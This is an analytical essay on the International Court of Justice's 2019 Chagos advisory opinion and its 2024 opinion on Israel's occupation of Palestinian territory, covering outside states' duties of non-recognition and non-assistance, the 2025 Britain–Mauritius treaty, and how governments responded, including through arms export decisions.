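In 1965, Britain detached the Chagos Archipelago from its colony of Mauritius, about 2,200 kilometres away in the Indian Ocean, so that the United States could build a military base on Diego Garcia, the largest island. Mauritius became independent without the islands in 1968. In its Chagos opinion of 25 February 2019, the International Court of Justice found that Britain had to end its administration of the islands as rapidly as possible, and that all members of the United Nations had to cooperate with the organisation to complete Mauritius's decolonization. The Court did not mention a duty on other states to withhold recognition or assistance, although it had imposed both duties in its opinions on Namibia and Israel's wall.

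### The detachment and the removals

Britain acquired Mauritius and its dependencies from France in 1814 and governed the Chagos as one of those dependencies until 1965. In February 1964 American and British officials began to discuss a military site on Diego Garcia. According to British documents described by the International Court of Justice, British officials believed that they could detach the islands by an Order in Council, a decree of the British government, without anyone's consent in Mauritius. They expected criticism at the United Nations, but thought it would lose most of its force if Mauritian ministers accepted the detachment first. They also thought it best to tell the ministers at the last moment.

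The ministers opposed the plan. Seewoosagur Ramgoolam, the colony's premier, offered a 99-year lease instead, but Britain replied that the Americans would not accept one. Ramgoolam met the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, on 23 September 1965. The day before, Wilson's private secretary wrote that the object was "to frighten him with hope", so that Ramgoolam would hope for independence and fear that he might not get it. At the meeting, Wilson told him that he could go home with independence or without it, and that Britain could detach the islands with his agreement or by order.

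Ramgoolam accepted in principle that day, and Britain announced its support for independence the next day. Britain promised up to £3 million and the return of the islands once it no longer needed them for defence, and later added fishing rights and the benefit of any oil or minerals. On 8 November it put the islands into a new colony, the British Indian Ocean Territory.

The islands' inhabitants, the Chagossians, were descended from slaves brought from Mozambique and Madagascar to work on the coconut plantations. In 1966 Britain agreed to let the United States use the islands for 50 years, later extended to 2036, and to resettle "any inhabitants". Between 1967 and 1973 it removed everyone still living there and stopped those who had left from coming back. In the early 1980s it paid about £4 million for the islanders in Mauritius. To collect a share, each had to sign or thumbprint a form giving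 up the right to return, written in English with no Creole translation. Only 12 people refused. Louis Olivier Bancoult, a Chagossian, won a ruling in 2000 against the ban on living on the islands, but Britain reimposed the ban through new orders in 2004, which the House of Lords upheld in 2008.

### A colonial question or a territorial dispute

Mauritius could not sue Britain over the islands because Britain would not consent. In 2015 an arbitral tribunal found that it had no power to decide who was sovereign, but held that Britain's promise to return the islands was binding. Mauritius and its allies then sought an advisory opinion. In June 2017 the General Assembly voted by 94 to 15, with 65 abstentions, to put two questions to the Court, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Seeking International Court's Advisory Opinion on Pre-independence Separation*. The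 Assembly asked whether the decolonization of Mauritius had been lawfully completed in 1968, and what consequences followed from Britain's continued administration of the Chagos.

The United States (2018) told the Court in its written statement that the request concerned a long-standing territorial dispute between two states. The judges answered that the Assembly wanted guidance on decolonization, which it had worked on since the 1940s. Joan Donoghue, the American judge, dissented because she thought that the questions of decolonization and sovereignty could not be separated, and that answering them bypassed Britain's repeated refusal to let a court decide the dispute.

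Diane Marie Amann (2019), in a case note on the opinion, replies that Britain accepted the Court's advisory jurisdiction when it ratified the Charter. That argument is too broad, since it would let the Assembly refer almost any dispute between two members to the Court. The Assembly's own record is a better answer. Mauritius had been on the list of non-self-governing territories since 1946, and within weeks of the detachment the Assembly urged Britain not to dismember it. Judge Peter Tomka saw a weakness in this answer too, since the Assembly then left the matter alone for half a century.

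### What a colony's ministers could agree to

The International Court of Justice first had to show that self-determination already bound Britain as customary law between 1965 and 1968. It relied mainly on resolution 1514. No state that took part in the 1960 vote on it contested the right itself, and the peoples of 28 more territories exercised that right during the 1960s. The Court also cited the 1966 Covenants and the 1970 declaration on friendly relations as confirmation, though a text adopted in 1970 cannot by itself prove what the law was in 1965.

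Klabbers (2019), in *Shrinking Self-determination*, argues that the Court could have avoided this difficulty. Article 73 of the Charter already obliged Britain to put the colony's interests first, and no one could plausibly say it had. He suspects that the judges chose self-determination to tie the right closely to colonies and give separatists elsewhere less to rely on. The judges said only that the right has a broad scope and that they were examining it in the context of decolonization.

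The Court then had to identify the territory. The right to self-determination belongs to the people of the colony as a whole, and nobody had shown the Court a case since 1960 in which a United Nations organ had approved detaching part of a colony to keep it under colonial rule. The Chagos were part of Mauritius in 1965, so Britain needed the free consent of the people of Mauritius to detach them, but it had only Ramgoolam's agreement.

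In paragraph 172 the Court held that this was not enough, because there could be no international agreement between Britain and ministers under its authority. A United Nations committee had observed at the time that the colony's constitution left Britain with nearly all the power. The Court said that consent needs "heightened scrutiny" when an administering power separates part of a territory to create a new colony. It found that the detachment was not based on the free and genuine will of the people concerned. Klabbers notes that the Court did not go so far as to call this coercion.

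It is less clear what would have passed the Court's scrutiny. Cyprus's delegate told the General Assembly in 2019 that coercion is always present in such bargains, which would mean that no colony can ever consent to losing territory. But the Court allowed for detachment by the people's free will, and scrutiny would be pointless if the answer were always no. One test may be what a refusal would have achieved. If Ramgoolam had refused, Britain could still have taken the islands by order, and Mauritius might have lost its chance of independence as well. A popular vote in which Mauritians could have chosen both to keep the islands and to become independent would have been much better evidence of their free will, but they never had one. Parties that favoured independence won the election of August 1967, but Britain had already detached the islands.

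Britain also argues that Mauritius reaffirmed the 1965 agreement many times after independence, when it was free to refuse. In 1973, for instance, Ramgoolam relied on the agreement when he reminded Britain of its promise to return the islands. The Court did not address this argument in its reasoning on consent. The likeliest reply is that Mauritius had already lost the islands and was holding Britain to the only terms it had. Ramgoolam told his parliament in 1979 that "we had no choice".

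### Paragraphs 176 to 182

The Court began its answer to the second question by listing, in paragraph 176, what governments had proposed. Some wanted Britain to leave at once, to compensate Mauritius or to help resettle the islanders. One thought Britain had to return the islands only when it no longer needed them for defence. A few wanted Britain and Mauritius to negotiate the timing. Some argued that outsiders had the familiar duties not to recognise the unlawful situation or help maintain it.

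The International Court of Justice then held that Britain's administration was a continuing wrongful act (paragraph 177) and had to end as rapidly as possible (178). The General Assembly was to decide the modalities (179). In paragraph 180, the Court said that respect for self-determination is an obligation *erga omnes*, so all states have a legal interest in protecting the right. It also said that all member states must cooperate with the United Nations to put the Assembly's modalities into effect, and quoted the 1970 declaration's duty to promote self-determination. Resettlement was a human rights matter for the Assembly to address (181), and paragraph 182 restated the duties of Britain and the other members. The judges adopted the clause on Britain's duty and the clause on other members' duty by thirteen votes to one each. Donoghue voted against both because she thought the Court should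 not have answered.

The duty to cooperate falls only on members of the United Nations, whereas the Wall opinion addressed all states. In paragraph 180 of the 2019 opinion, the duty is to put into effect the modalities the General Assembly chooses, so a government would have nothing to do until the Assembly had chosen some. The operative clause is broader, because it requires cooperation "to complete the decolonization of Mauritius" and does not mention modalities, but it gives no example of a required act. The Namibia opinion of 1971, by contrast, specified which treaties governments must not sign.

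The Court did not explain why it left out the duties of non-recognition and non-assistance, although it recorded the request for them in paragraph 176. Neither account of where these duties come from easily explains the omission. If they follow from *erga omnes* status, they should have applied here, because the Court had just affirmed that status. If they follow from a serious breach of a peremptory norm, the removal of an entire population and fifty years of unlawful administration would seem serious enough. Perhaps the judges did not want to call the norm peremptory. Klabbers reports that Judges Sebutinde and Robinson thought the Court should have done so.

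Whatever the reason, the omission helped the United States more than any other outside power. The American base depends on an agreement in which Britain acts as sovereign over the islands, and duties like those in the Namibia opinion would have put that agreement in doubt. But the Court did not say that outsiders were free to recognise or assist Britain's administration, so a government that treats the omission as permission is taking a risk.

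### From a legal interest to a duty

In paragraph 180, the Court said that every state has a legal interest in protecting self-determination, and in the next sentence that every UN member has a duty to cooperate with the organization. Several commentators took the interest to be the reason for the duty. Eggett and Thin (2019), in *Clarification and Conflation*, warn that this confuses standing to complain with a duty to act. Judge Higgins had raised the same problem about the Wall opinion.

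They do credit the Court with one improvement. In 2019 it spoke of an *obligation erga omnes*, where in 1995 it had spoken of a *right*. When a state breaches an obligation owed to everyone, the rest of the world has a claim. Many rights, such as a coastal state's rights in its own waters, hold against everyone, but the rest of the world gains no claim when one state ignores them.

Eggett and Thin doubt that Article 41 of the 2001 articles could explain the duty to cooperate, because it requires states to cooperate in ending a serious breach, but not necessarily through the United Nations, and because the Court used neither the word "peremptory" nor the rest of the article. They also doubt that the judges meant to create a new consequence of *erga omnes* obligations in a few lines at the end of an opinion. They suggest reading the two sentences separately. The duty to cooperate would then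 be a customary rule in its own right, which the 1970 declaration reflects.

The duty could also rest on Article 56 of the Charter, in which UN members pledge to act in cooperation with the organisation. That would explain why the Court addressed only "Member States". Custom and the Charter are both better bases for the duty than *erga omnes* status, because they actually set out duties. The choice between custom and the Charter matters little in practice, since nearly every state is a UN member.

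The Assembly's authority is still in question, because its resolutions on matters like this are normally recommendations. If every member must put into effect the modalities it sets, then 116 governments can bind the rest by a vote, a power the Charter generally reserves for the Security Council. The duty is easier to defend as a duty of conduct, under which a member would have to consider the Assembly's plan in good faith and not obstruct it, but could still disagree about the means.

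### The Assembly's deadline

The UN General Assembly's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on the legal consequences* (2019), or resolution 73/295, came three months after the Court's opinion and went further than it on several points.

| Matter | Court, February 2019 | Assembly, May 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| British administration | Must end as rapidly as possible | Must end unconditionally within six months |
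| Status of the islands | Part of the colony of Mauritius when Britain detached them | Part of the territory of Mauritius |
| Other member states | Must cooperate with the United Nations | Should cooperate and do nothing to impede or delay decolonization |
| International organisations | No instruction | Should recognise the islands as Mauritian and give no effect to acts of the British Indian Ocean Territory |
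| Resettlement | A human rights matter for the Assembly | Urgent, and Britain should not obstruct it |

The Assembly therefore restored a form of non-recognition, but addressed it to United Nations agencies and other international organisations. It asked states to cooperate and not to obstruct, but did not expressly ask them to withhold recognition.

The vote was 116 to 6, with 56 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Welcomes International Court of Justice Opinion on Chagos Archipelago*, Australia, Hungary, Israel and the Maldives joined Britain and the United States in opposing the text. Britain complained that the Court had not specified a deadline or called for the other measures. The objection about the deadline is weak, because the Court had left the timetable and other practical steps to the Assembly. The American delegate had a better point when he said that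 the Court had not declared Mauritius sovereign. But the Court had required Britain to respect the territorial integrity of Mauritius, "including the Chagos Archipelago", and it is hard to see who else could be sovereign once Britain left.

Mauritius had offered to write a joint resolution with Britain that dealt with British security concerns, and promised a long-term arrangement for the base. Britain let the deadline pass in November 2019. The following year, in a statement on the British Indian Ocean Territory's website titled *United Nations Secretary General's Report*, Britain repeated its position that the Court and the Assembly were the wrong places to settle a dispute between two states.

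### The opinion in another court

The Maldives had voted against the resolution partly because it feared for its own claims to the seabed. In 2019 Mauritius brought a case before a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to fix the maritime boundary between the Maldives and the Chagos. According to a summary by the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the Maldives replied that Britain was an "indispensable third party". It argued that the chamber could not divide the sea without deciding who owned the islands, and that Britain had not agreed to take part. Portugal had lost the East Timor case because of this same argument, known as the Monetary Gold argument.

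This time it failed, and in January 2021 the chamber found that it had jurisdiction (International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, *Special Chamber Finds That It Has Jurisdiction to Adjudicate upon the Dispute*, 2021). It reasoned that although an advisory opinion is not binding, the Court's legal findings in one still carry authority. Because the Court had found that Britain must leave, the chamber held that Britain's claim to the islands was a mere assertion and could not block the case.

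The chamber's task in 2021 was easier because it had a judicial finding on the absent state's position, whereas Portugal had been able to offer only United Nations resolutions. *The Legal Effect of ICJ Advisory Opinions Redefined?* (Eichberger, 2021) calls the chamber's view of advisory opinions a "progressive interpretation", meaning one that develops the law. Britain had consented to neither proceeding, yet the two decisions together left its claim with almost no legal weight. That makes Donoghue's objection look stronger than it did in 2019. However, the chamber's judgment bound only Mauritius and the Maldives, and did not order Britain to do anything.

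### The treaty of May 2025

Britain and Mauritius signed a treaty on 22 May 2025. Britain would recognise Mauritian sovereignty over the whole archipelago, and Mauritius would let Britain and the United States keep the base on Diego Garcia for 99 years. E-International Relations' *Chagos Deal Is Done* (2025) puts the price at about £101 million a year. It adds that Britain could veto construction within 24 nautical miles of Diego Garcia, and that Mauritius could resettle people on the other islands. The Mauritian prime minister who signed, Navin Ramgoolam, is the son of the premier who asked for a 99-year lease in 1965.

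The British government said that without a deal, legal proceedings could have made the base inoperable. It was worried about the 2021 ruling and the possibility of another. E-International Relations reports that the government also feared for the base's satellite communications, which depend on access to radio frequencies under United Nations authority, and thought the risk of lawsuits might keep contractors away. These fears suggest that the Assembly was shrewd to address organisations as well as states, since a base can depend on many bodies that never vote on sovereignty. But the government was defending an expensive treaty against its critics, so it had a strong reason to stress the danger, and it had ignored the Assembly's deadline for more than five years.

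It is debatable whether the treaty fulfils the Court's opinion. The General Assembly had demanded unconditional withdrawal, but the treaty includes a lease. However, an independent state may lease its land, and Mauritius had offered such an arrangement before Britain negotiated. The Court applied "heightened scrutiny" to the consent of a colony's ministers. In negotiating the treaty, Mauritius was still bargaining with the government that held its islands, but it could refuse the terms without losing its independence.

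### The American position

The treaty had not come into force by early November 2026. The United States at first supported it, and its secretary of state, Marco Rubio, welcomed the signing, but President Donald Trump turned against it in January 2026. The Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026) links the change to quarrels over Greenland and over Britain's refusal to let the United States use the island for offensive operations against Iran. The British Parliament did not pass the legislation to carry out the treaty. Melley's *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos* (2026) reports that Trump called the treaty a "terrible deal" again in September, and that the British defence secretary, Wes Streeting, said Britain "can't go ahead without American support".

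Streeting's remark may describe the politics accurately, but it is hard to defend as law because the Court did not make Britain's duty depend on a third state's approval. Britain has also cited its agreement with the United States, which runs to 2036, but a promise to one state does not normally excuse a breach of an obligation owed to others. On the Court's reasoning, the United States, as a UN member, must also cooperate in completing decolonization. It can argue that it objects to a bad bargain rather than to Mauritius's rights, but this would be more convincing if it had proposed another way for Britain to leave and had not told the Assembly in 2019 that it supported British sovereignty.

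On 4 November 2026 the new British prime minister, Andy Burnham, and Navin Ramgoolam agreed to work on a shared plan by the end of the year, according to The Rio Times' *Mauritius and UK Set Year-End Chagos Plan* (2026). A month earlier Ramgoolam had reportedly warned that legal action would become inevitable if Britain did not settle the matter quickly. The Institute for Security Studies argues that by offering the lease Mauritius made its sovereignty depend on the changing priorities of great powers. The alternative was to wait for Britain to follow a non-binding opinion, which Britain had not done.

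### The Chagossians' claim

Many Chagossians object that states have again decided their future without them. Just before the signing in 2025, Bertrice Pompe, a British national born on Diego Garcia, obtained an injunction on the ground that the deal excluded her people. TRT World's *'Completing decolonisation'* reports that a judge lifted it after a hearing because keeping it would have "substantially prejudiced" Britain's interests. That reason concerned the harm of delay and had little to do with whether anyone had listened to the Chagossians. Infobae's *Por qué el Reino Unido resolvió entregar las Islas Chagos a Mauricio* (2026) reports that some Chagossians want independence rather than Mauritian rule.

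The Court never considered whether the Chagossians are a people with their own right to self-determination. Klabbers calls the Assembly's question "exceedingly clever" because it avoided that issue by asking about the decolonization of Mauritius. In paragraph 181 the Court referred to "Mauritian nationals, including those of Chagossian origin" and treated their return as a matter of human rights. The Assembly then made explicit that the consent of "the people of Mauritius" was what had been missing.

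Mauritius can reply that the right belonged to the colony as a whole. If the inhabitants of each island group could choose separately, an administering power could keep the most useful part of a colony by winning over a few hundred people. It could also remove the inhabitants first and then negotiate with whoever was left. Not all Chagossians share Pompe's view. Bancoult, speaking for 354 Chagossians in Mauritius, told PassBlue (2020) that Britain should obey United Nations rules but did not.

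This reply addresses the claim to a separate state but not the complaint about consultation. A group can have a right to be heard about its homeland without having a right to secede. Klabbers describes what remains of self-determination outside the colonial setting as a right to be taken seriously when others decide one's fate, and the Chagossians have a strong case for at least that. Consultation would have mattered because they might have contested the ban on living on Diego Garcia, which the treaty keeps in place. If the treaty enters into force and the parties do not amend it, everyone Britain expelled from that island will be dead before the 99 years are over.

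## The 2024 opinion on the Palestinian territories and what states did

The Court left the duties of non-recognition and non-assistance out of its Chagos opinion without saying why. Five years later it restored both, in a case where many more governments had trade, arms contracts and embassies at stake. In December 2022 the General Assembly had asked the Court about Israel's policies in the Palestinian territory it has occupied since 1967 (the West Bank, East Jerusalem and the Gaza Strip) and how they affected the legal status of the occupation. In the International Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion of 19 July 2024* (2024), eleven of the fifteen judges found Israel's presence there unlawful. The ruling's effect is hard to measure because Israel had by then been at war in Gaza for nine months, and some governments had already changed their policies because of the war.

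### Two grounds for an unlawful presence

International law allows an army that takes land while defending its own country to occupy it for a time, under rules on how to treat the inhabitants. If the army breaks those rules, for instance by demolishing families' homes as a punishment, it has to stop doing so, but it does not normally have to leave. The International Court of Justice therefore based its finding that Israel's presence was itself unlawful on the rules on when a state may use force at all, together with the right to self-determination. It reasoned that an occupation is a continuing use of force, so the rules on force apply for as long as it lasts.

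The Court based its opinion partly on annexation. Israel had applied its own laws in parts of the territory, carried out government functions there and moved in growing numbers of its citizens. The judges took this as evidence that Israel intended to stay permanently. A state may not acquire territory by force, and the Court held that Israel's security concerns could not override that prohibition.

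The other ground was the long denial of self-determination. The Court divided the right into parts and found that Israel had impeded each one. A people has a right to the integrity of its territory, but settlements and their roads had broken the West Bank into enclaves. It has a right not to be dispersed, but Israeli policies had contributed to Palestinians leaving East Jerusalem and Area C, which covers more than 60 per cent of the West Bank. Less than 1 per cent of Area C was available for Palestinian construction, and an Israeli official confirmed in 2023 that his administration refused over 90 per cent of Palestinians' permit requests. A people also has a right to its natural resources and to choose its political status and development. The Court said an occupier may not leave a population indefinitely "in a state of suspension and uncertainty" while absorbing parts of its land.

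The judges called this a "sustained abuse" of Israel's position as an occupying power. They concluded that Israel had to leave as rapidly as possible. They also concluded, by fourteen votes to one, that it had to stop new settlement activity immediately, evacuate all settlers and make reparation. They did not say when Israel's presence had become unlawful, so a government that had dealt with Israel in the territory for decades could not tell from the opinion how many of those dealings were in doubt.

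### The missing link

Three of the four judges who voted against this finding agreed with much of the reasoning that led to it. In the *Joint opinion of Judges Tomka, Abraham and Aurescu* (2024), they agreed that the settlements are illegal and that Israel has been trying to absorb most of Area C. But they thought the majority's argument had a "missing link" between illegal conduct in the territory and an illegal presence there. They wrote that every military occupation hinders self-determination to some extent, and that this alone cannot make an occupation unlawful. They would have told Israel to reverse the annexation, and to end the occupation once its security no longer required it.

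Suppose a man lawfully enters his neighbour's flat to stop a flood, then changes the locks and rents out a bedroom. The three judges would make him hand over the keys and evict the lodger, but would let the man stay until the flood stops. The majority would tell him to leave, because he is using the flood to take the flat.

The majority's view is stronger where the evidence of annexation is clear. *Separate opinion of Judge Cleveland* argues that using an occupation to acquire land makes the occupier's presence unlawful, whatever its claim of self-defence. *Declaration of Judge Tladi* argues that the scale of the violations had removed any pretence that Israel's presence was temporary. If an occupier could keep its army in place after such a finding by promising to repeal some laws, the prohibition on conquest would do little to constrain it.

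The argument works much less well for Gaza. Israel removed its settlers from Gaza in 2005, and the Court did not find that it had annexed the territory or tried to. The majority justified including Gaza in a single paragraph, on the ground that the whole Palestinian territory is one unit in which the Palestinians should exercise their right. Cleveland voted for the main finding but thought the Court had not justified it for Gaza. A people's right can cover a whole territory while an army has different reasons for being in different parts of it. The opinion also did not consider Israel's response to the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, so it is unclear what the duty to withdraw meant for Gaza during the war.

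Ronen (2024) considers the ruling an important development but regrets how much uncertainty the judges showed about its doctrinal basis (*In ICJ Advisory Opinion on Israel in the Occupied Palestinian Territory*). According to the Israel Democracy Institute, every judge but one wrote separately. Outside powers therefore have a clear result to follow, but less guidance on whether the same reasoning applies to other occupations.

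### Security and negotiation

Tomka and colleagues thought the relevant question was whether Israel could withdraw completely, with no guarantees, without exposing itself to substantial threats. They doubted it because Hamas controlled Gaza and denied that Israel had any right to exist. Julia Sebutinde, the Ugandan judge and the Court's vice-president, voted against every part of the opinion except the finding on jurisdiction. In *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Sebutinde* (2024), she calls the results of the 2005 withdrawal from Gaza disastrous for Israel and warns that extremists could fill a similar vacuum in the West Bank.

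Tladi accepts that Israel faces real threats, and adds that Palestinians have security interests too. But he argues that the law protects security through particular rules, such as the right of self-defence, not through a general exception to every other rule. If fear for its security were enough to justify using force, a state could invade a neighbour to stop it from joining a defensive alliance. This is a good answer to anyone who defends annexation or settlements on security grounds, though the three judges did not do so. It is less helpful for deciding how fast an army can safely leave.

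The Court's wording may allow for that. It told Israel to stop new settlement activity "immediately" but to end its presence "as rapidly as possible". According to the journal JUSTICE, Judge Yuji Iwasawa of Japan stressed that Israel did not have to withdraw "immediately and unconditionally". Sebutinde thought that the Court's silence about Israel's security made the two phrases mean the same thing. Iwasawa's reading fits the text better because it explains why the Court chose different words. On that reading, Israel could comply by withdrawing on a timetable with security arrangements, but not by waiting for perfect security.

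The dissenters also thought the Court had damaged the agreed process for settling the conflict. Under the Oslo Accords of 1993 and 1995, Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization were to negotiate borders, settlements, refugees, Jerusalem and security together. Sebutinde wanted the Court to recommend that the parties negotiate the timing and manner of withdrawal under United Nations supervision. She also pointed out that Israel has its own claims to parts of the territory and had not consented to the Court deciding them.

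The Court replied that the Accords do not permit Israel to annex land or stay permanently for security reasons, and that an occupying power cannot attach conditions to the existence of a people's right to self-determination. Negotiations are still the obvious way to settle borders and guarantees, but they are a poor reason for staying in the meantime. The side that holds the land loses least when talks fail, and Israel had held the territory for 57 years when the Court gave its opinion.

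### How far the peremptory norm reaches

For the first time, the Court called self-determination a peremptory norm, but only "in cases of foreign occupation such as the present case". It did not explain the qualification. The two judges who disagreed about whether outsiders' duties come from the norm's peremptory or *erga omnes* status also read this phrase differently.

Tladi takes it to describe the part of the right at issue, a people's right not to have a foreign occupation impede its self-determination. On his reading, the Court left open whether other parts of the right are also peremptory. He compares this to calling the ban on aggression peremptory, which does not imply that the wider ban on the use of force isn't peremptory.

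Cleveland reads the phrase more narrowly. Any occupation, even a lawful one, temporarily denies people some control over their affairs. In her view, the Court meant occupations that resemble foreign domination, as Israel's does because it has lasted for decades, involves annexation and suppresses the Palestinians' right to self-determination. She thinks the right's peremptory status is clearest for colonies, and describes the right as a whole as broad and indeterminate.

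An army might repel an invasion and then hold a strip of the invader's land for a year while the two governments negotiate. Under Cleveland's reading, the people there would have lost some self-government, but nobody would have broken a peremptory norm. Tladi's wording could cover this case if the army obstructed the people's choice of political status, though a short and genuinely temporary occupation might not do that. Neither reading settles what a minority inside an independent state can claim, but Cleveland's emphasis on foreign domination gives such a minority little support.

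By Tladi's count, only five of the 86 governments that commented on the International Law Commission's conclusions in 2022 questioned the peremptory status of self-determination: Britain, Estonia, Israel, Morocco and the United States. Three of them were defending their own control of a disputed territory, which may help explain their position. Tladi adds that a peace agreement that departed from a peremptory norm would be void. Israel therefore could not rely on the Oslo Accords even if they permitted its continued presence.

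### What the Court required of outsiders

Paragraphs 273 to 279 of the 2024 opinion contain the fullest statement of outsiders' duties since the Namibia opinion. The International Court of Justice first found that Israel had broken several obligations owed to all states (*erga omnes*), including those to respect Palestinian self-determination and not to acquire territory by force. It then applied the four duties from the Wall opinion to Israel's whole presence in the territories. States must not recognize that presence as legal or help maintain it, and must see that obstacles to Palestinian self-determination end. Parties to the Fourth Geneva Convention must also ensure that Israel complies with humanitarian law. Finally, the Chagos opinion had required UN members to cooperate in carrying out measures chosen by the General Assembly, and the Court extended this duty to all states and to measures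 chosen by the Security Council.

Paragraph 278 sets more specific duties for members of the United Nations. They must not recognise changes to the territory's physical character, population, institutions or status unless the parties have agreed to them in negotiations. They must also distinguish between Israel and the occupied territory in their dealings. As in the Namibia opinion, this duty rules out treaties in which the occupier claims to act for the territory, economic dealings that may entrench its presence there, and diplomatic missions that imply recognition of that presence. The Court also told states to take steps to prevent trade or investment that helps to maintain the unlawful situation.

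The duty to prevent private trade and investment demands more than the others because a government has to do something about importers, banks and builders, as well as being careful about its own treaties and embassies. The Court did not say what a government must do, so one could argue that a warning to businesses is enough, though a warning that leaves the trade unchanged would hardly count as a step to prevent it.

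The basis of these specific duties is uncertain. The judges introduced them by "taking note" of Security Council and General Assembly resolutions, some of which only call on states to act. The judges also left these duties out of the operative clause, which endorsed non-recognition and non-assistance in general terms by twelve votes to three. Peter Tomka, the Slovak judge, voted with the majority although he did not think Israel's presence unlawful. His main reason, given in *Declaration of Judge Tomka* (2024), was that states should not help Israel annex the territory. His vote suggests that outside states' duties could rest on the annexation alone and would survive if the Court's more disputed finding, that Israel's presence is unlawful, turned out to be wrong.

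By the same majority, the Court held that international organisations, including the United Nations, must also not recognise the situation as legal. This matters because these organisations decide on development loans, technical standards and similar matters without each member government acting separately. In 2019 the Court had left it to the General Assembly to address such organisations.

Kohelet Policy Forum, an Israeli think tank, argues in *What Does the ICJ AO Really Mean* (2025) that the opinion does not oblige states to impose economic sanctions or arms embargoes. It was responding to UN experts who had called for a full arms embargo and a ban on settlement goods. Kohelet is right that the Court's account of outsiders' duties mentions neither sanctions nor weapons. But a ban on settlement goods is the natural way to prevent trade that sustains the settlements, and supplying weapons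 can breach the duty not to help maintain the occupation. A rifle for soldiers who guard a settlement helps maintain the occupation, whereas a missile that intercepts rockets over Tel Aviv does not obviously do so. The duty therefore requires governments to consider what a weapon is for, but a full arms embargo goes further than the Court's text.

Trade bans can also hurt Palestinians, who depend on Israel for basic goods. The Court cited the passage of the Namibia opinion that protects inhabitants from the effects of non-recognition, but did not restate the protection in its own words.

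The table shows how the duties changed over four rulings. "Reasoning only" means the judges stated a duty but left it out of the clause they voted on.

| Duty of outsiders | East Timor, 1995 | Wall, 2004 | Chagos, 2019 | Palestinian territories, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-recognition | Not decided | All states | Not stated | All states and international organisations |
| Non-assistance | Not decided | All states | Not stated | All states |
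| Cooperation with the United Nations | Not stated | Reasoning only, by quoting the 1970 declaration | UN members | All states, reasoning only |
| Seeing that obstacles to self-determination end | Not stated | All states, reasoning only | Not stated | All states, reasoning only |
| Ensuring respect for humanitarian law | Not stated | Parties to the Fourth Geneva Convention | Not stated | Parties to the Convention, reasoning only |
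| Distinguishing the territory in treaties, trade, investment and diplomacy | Not decided | Not stated | Not stated | UN members, reasoning only |
| Vote on outsiders' duties | None | 13 to 2 | 13 to 1 | 12 to 3 |

The 2024 opinion listed more duties than the 2004 opinion, but it moved the duty to ensure respect for humanitarian law from the operative clause, on which the judges vote, into the reasoning. The Court did not explain the change.

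### Twenty years after the Wall opinion

Eleven days after the Wall opinion, the General Assembly voted 150 to 6, with 10 abstentions, to demand that Israel comply with the opinion and to call on all members to observe their own duties. All European Union members voted in favour. In 2006 the Assembly set up a register of damage caused by the wall, which records claims but does not pay them. The Security Council did nothing to enforce the opinion. Israel kept building the wall, and in 2005 its Supreme Court declined to follow the opinion, although it ordered the government to reconsider part of the route.

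A few outsiders did act on the distinction between Israel and the territory. In 2009 Norway's state pension fund sold its shares in Elbit, an Israeli defence company, because Elbit supplied surveillance equipment for the wall. In 2010 the EU's Court of Justice held that goods from settlements did not qualify for the tariff preferences in the EU's agreement with Israel. It relied on the law of treaties, as it later did for Western Sahara. In 2019 the court required labels to say when food came from a settlement, and cited the Wall opinion for the Palestinians' right to self-determination. In 2016 the Security Council called on states to distinguish between Israel and the territories in their dealings.

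The Wall opinion had some effect, but it was slow and mostly limited to labels, tariffs and individual investments. No major trading partner banned settlement goods.

### The Assembly's deadline of September 2025

On 18 September 2024 the General Assembly gave Israel twelve months to end its unlawful presence, in a resolution adopted by 124 votes to 14, with 43 abstentions. It called on states to take steps towards ending imports of settlement goods, and to stop sending Israel arms where there were reasonable grounds to suspect that it might use them in the occupied territory. It also asked states to sanction people and companies that help maintain Israel's presence.

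The resolution received 26 fewer votes than the one in 2004, despite twenty more years of settlement building and a far more detailed opinion. Britain and Germany supported the earlier resolution but abstained on this one. A likely reason is that the 2004 resolution required very little of outside states, while this one named goods and weapons that they were still buying and selling. Vote counts alone are therefore a misleading measure of how seriously governments took either ruling.

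Israel was still in the territory when the deadline passed. In August 2025 it had approved about 3,400 homes in E1, an area east of Jerusalem where building would make it harder to travel between the north and south of the West Bank. The Assembly had also asked Switzerland to hold a conference of the parties to the Fourth Geneva Convention, but the Swiss government cancelled it in March 2025 because the parties could not agree on a text.

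### Arms exports and the war

The best-known cases about arms began before the opinion. In February 2024, five months before it, a Dutch appeal court ordered the government to stop exporting parts for F-35 fighter jets to Israel, because of a clear risk that Israel would use them in serious violations of humanitarian law in Gaza. In October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court told the government to reassess the export licence within six weeks, and left the exports suspended in the meantime.

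Palestinian and Dutch organisations tested the duties of outsiders more directly in a broader Dutch case, asking the courts to stop all arms exports to Israel and all trade with the settlements. A district court refused in December 2024 and an appeal court upheld that result in November 2025, leaving the government considerable discretion over its foreign policy. The 2024 opinion set out more specific duties than the 2004 one, but the Dutch courts still did not enforce them against the government.

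Britain suspended about 30 of some 350 arms export licences in September 2024, six weeks after the opinion, but its stated reason was the risk of serious violations in Gaza, which the opinion did not cover. It exempted F-35 parts that went into a shared international pool. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exemption. The High Court dismissed the case in June 2025 because it considered the decision one for ministers, who answer to Parliament.

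Nicaragua sued Germany in the International Court of Justice, accusing it of assisting Israel's violations through arms sales and other support. In April 2024 the judges voted fifteen to one against ordering emergency measures. Germany had told them that the monthly value of its military export licences for Israel had fallen from about €200 million in October 2023 to about €1 million in March 2024. The judges reminded all states of their duties when they supply arms to parties in a conflict, and let the case continue.

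Nicaragua's case may still fail because Israel is not a party to it, just as Portugal's case over East Timor failed because Indonesia was not a party. The 2024 opinion could help with claims about the occupation, much as the Chagos opinion helped Mauritius against the Maldives. It can't help with claims about how Israel has fought in Gaza since October 2023, because the Court excluded that conduct from the opinion.

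Germany's policy is the clearest sign that governments changed their positions on weapons because of the fighting rather than the opinion. In August 2025, after Israel decided to take over Gaza City, Germany stopped approving exports that Israel could use in Gaza. It lifted the restriction that November, after a ceasefire, although the occupation had not ended and the opinion had not changed.

### Settlement goods and the ruling

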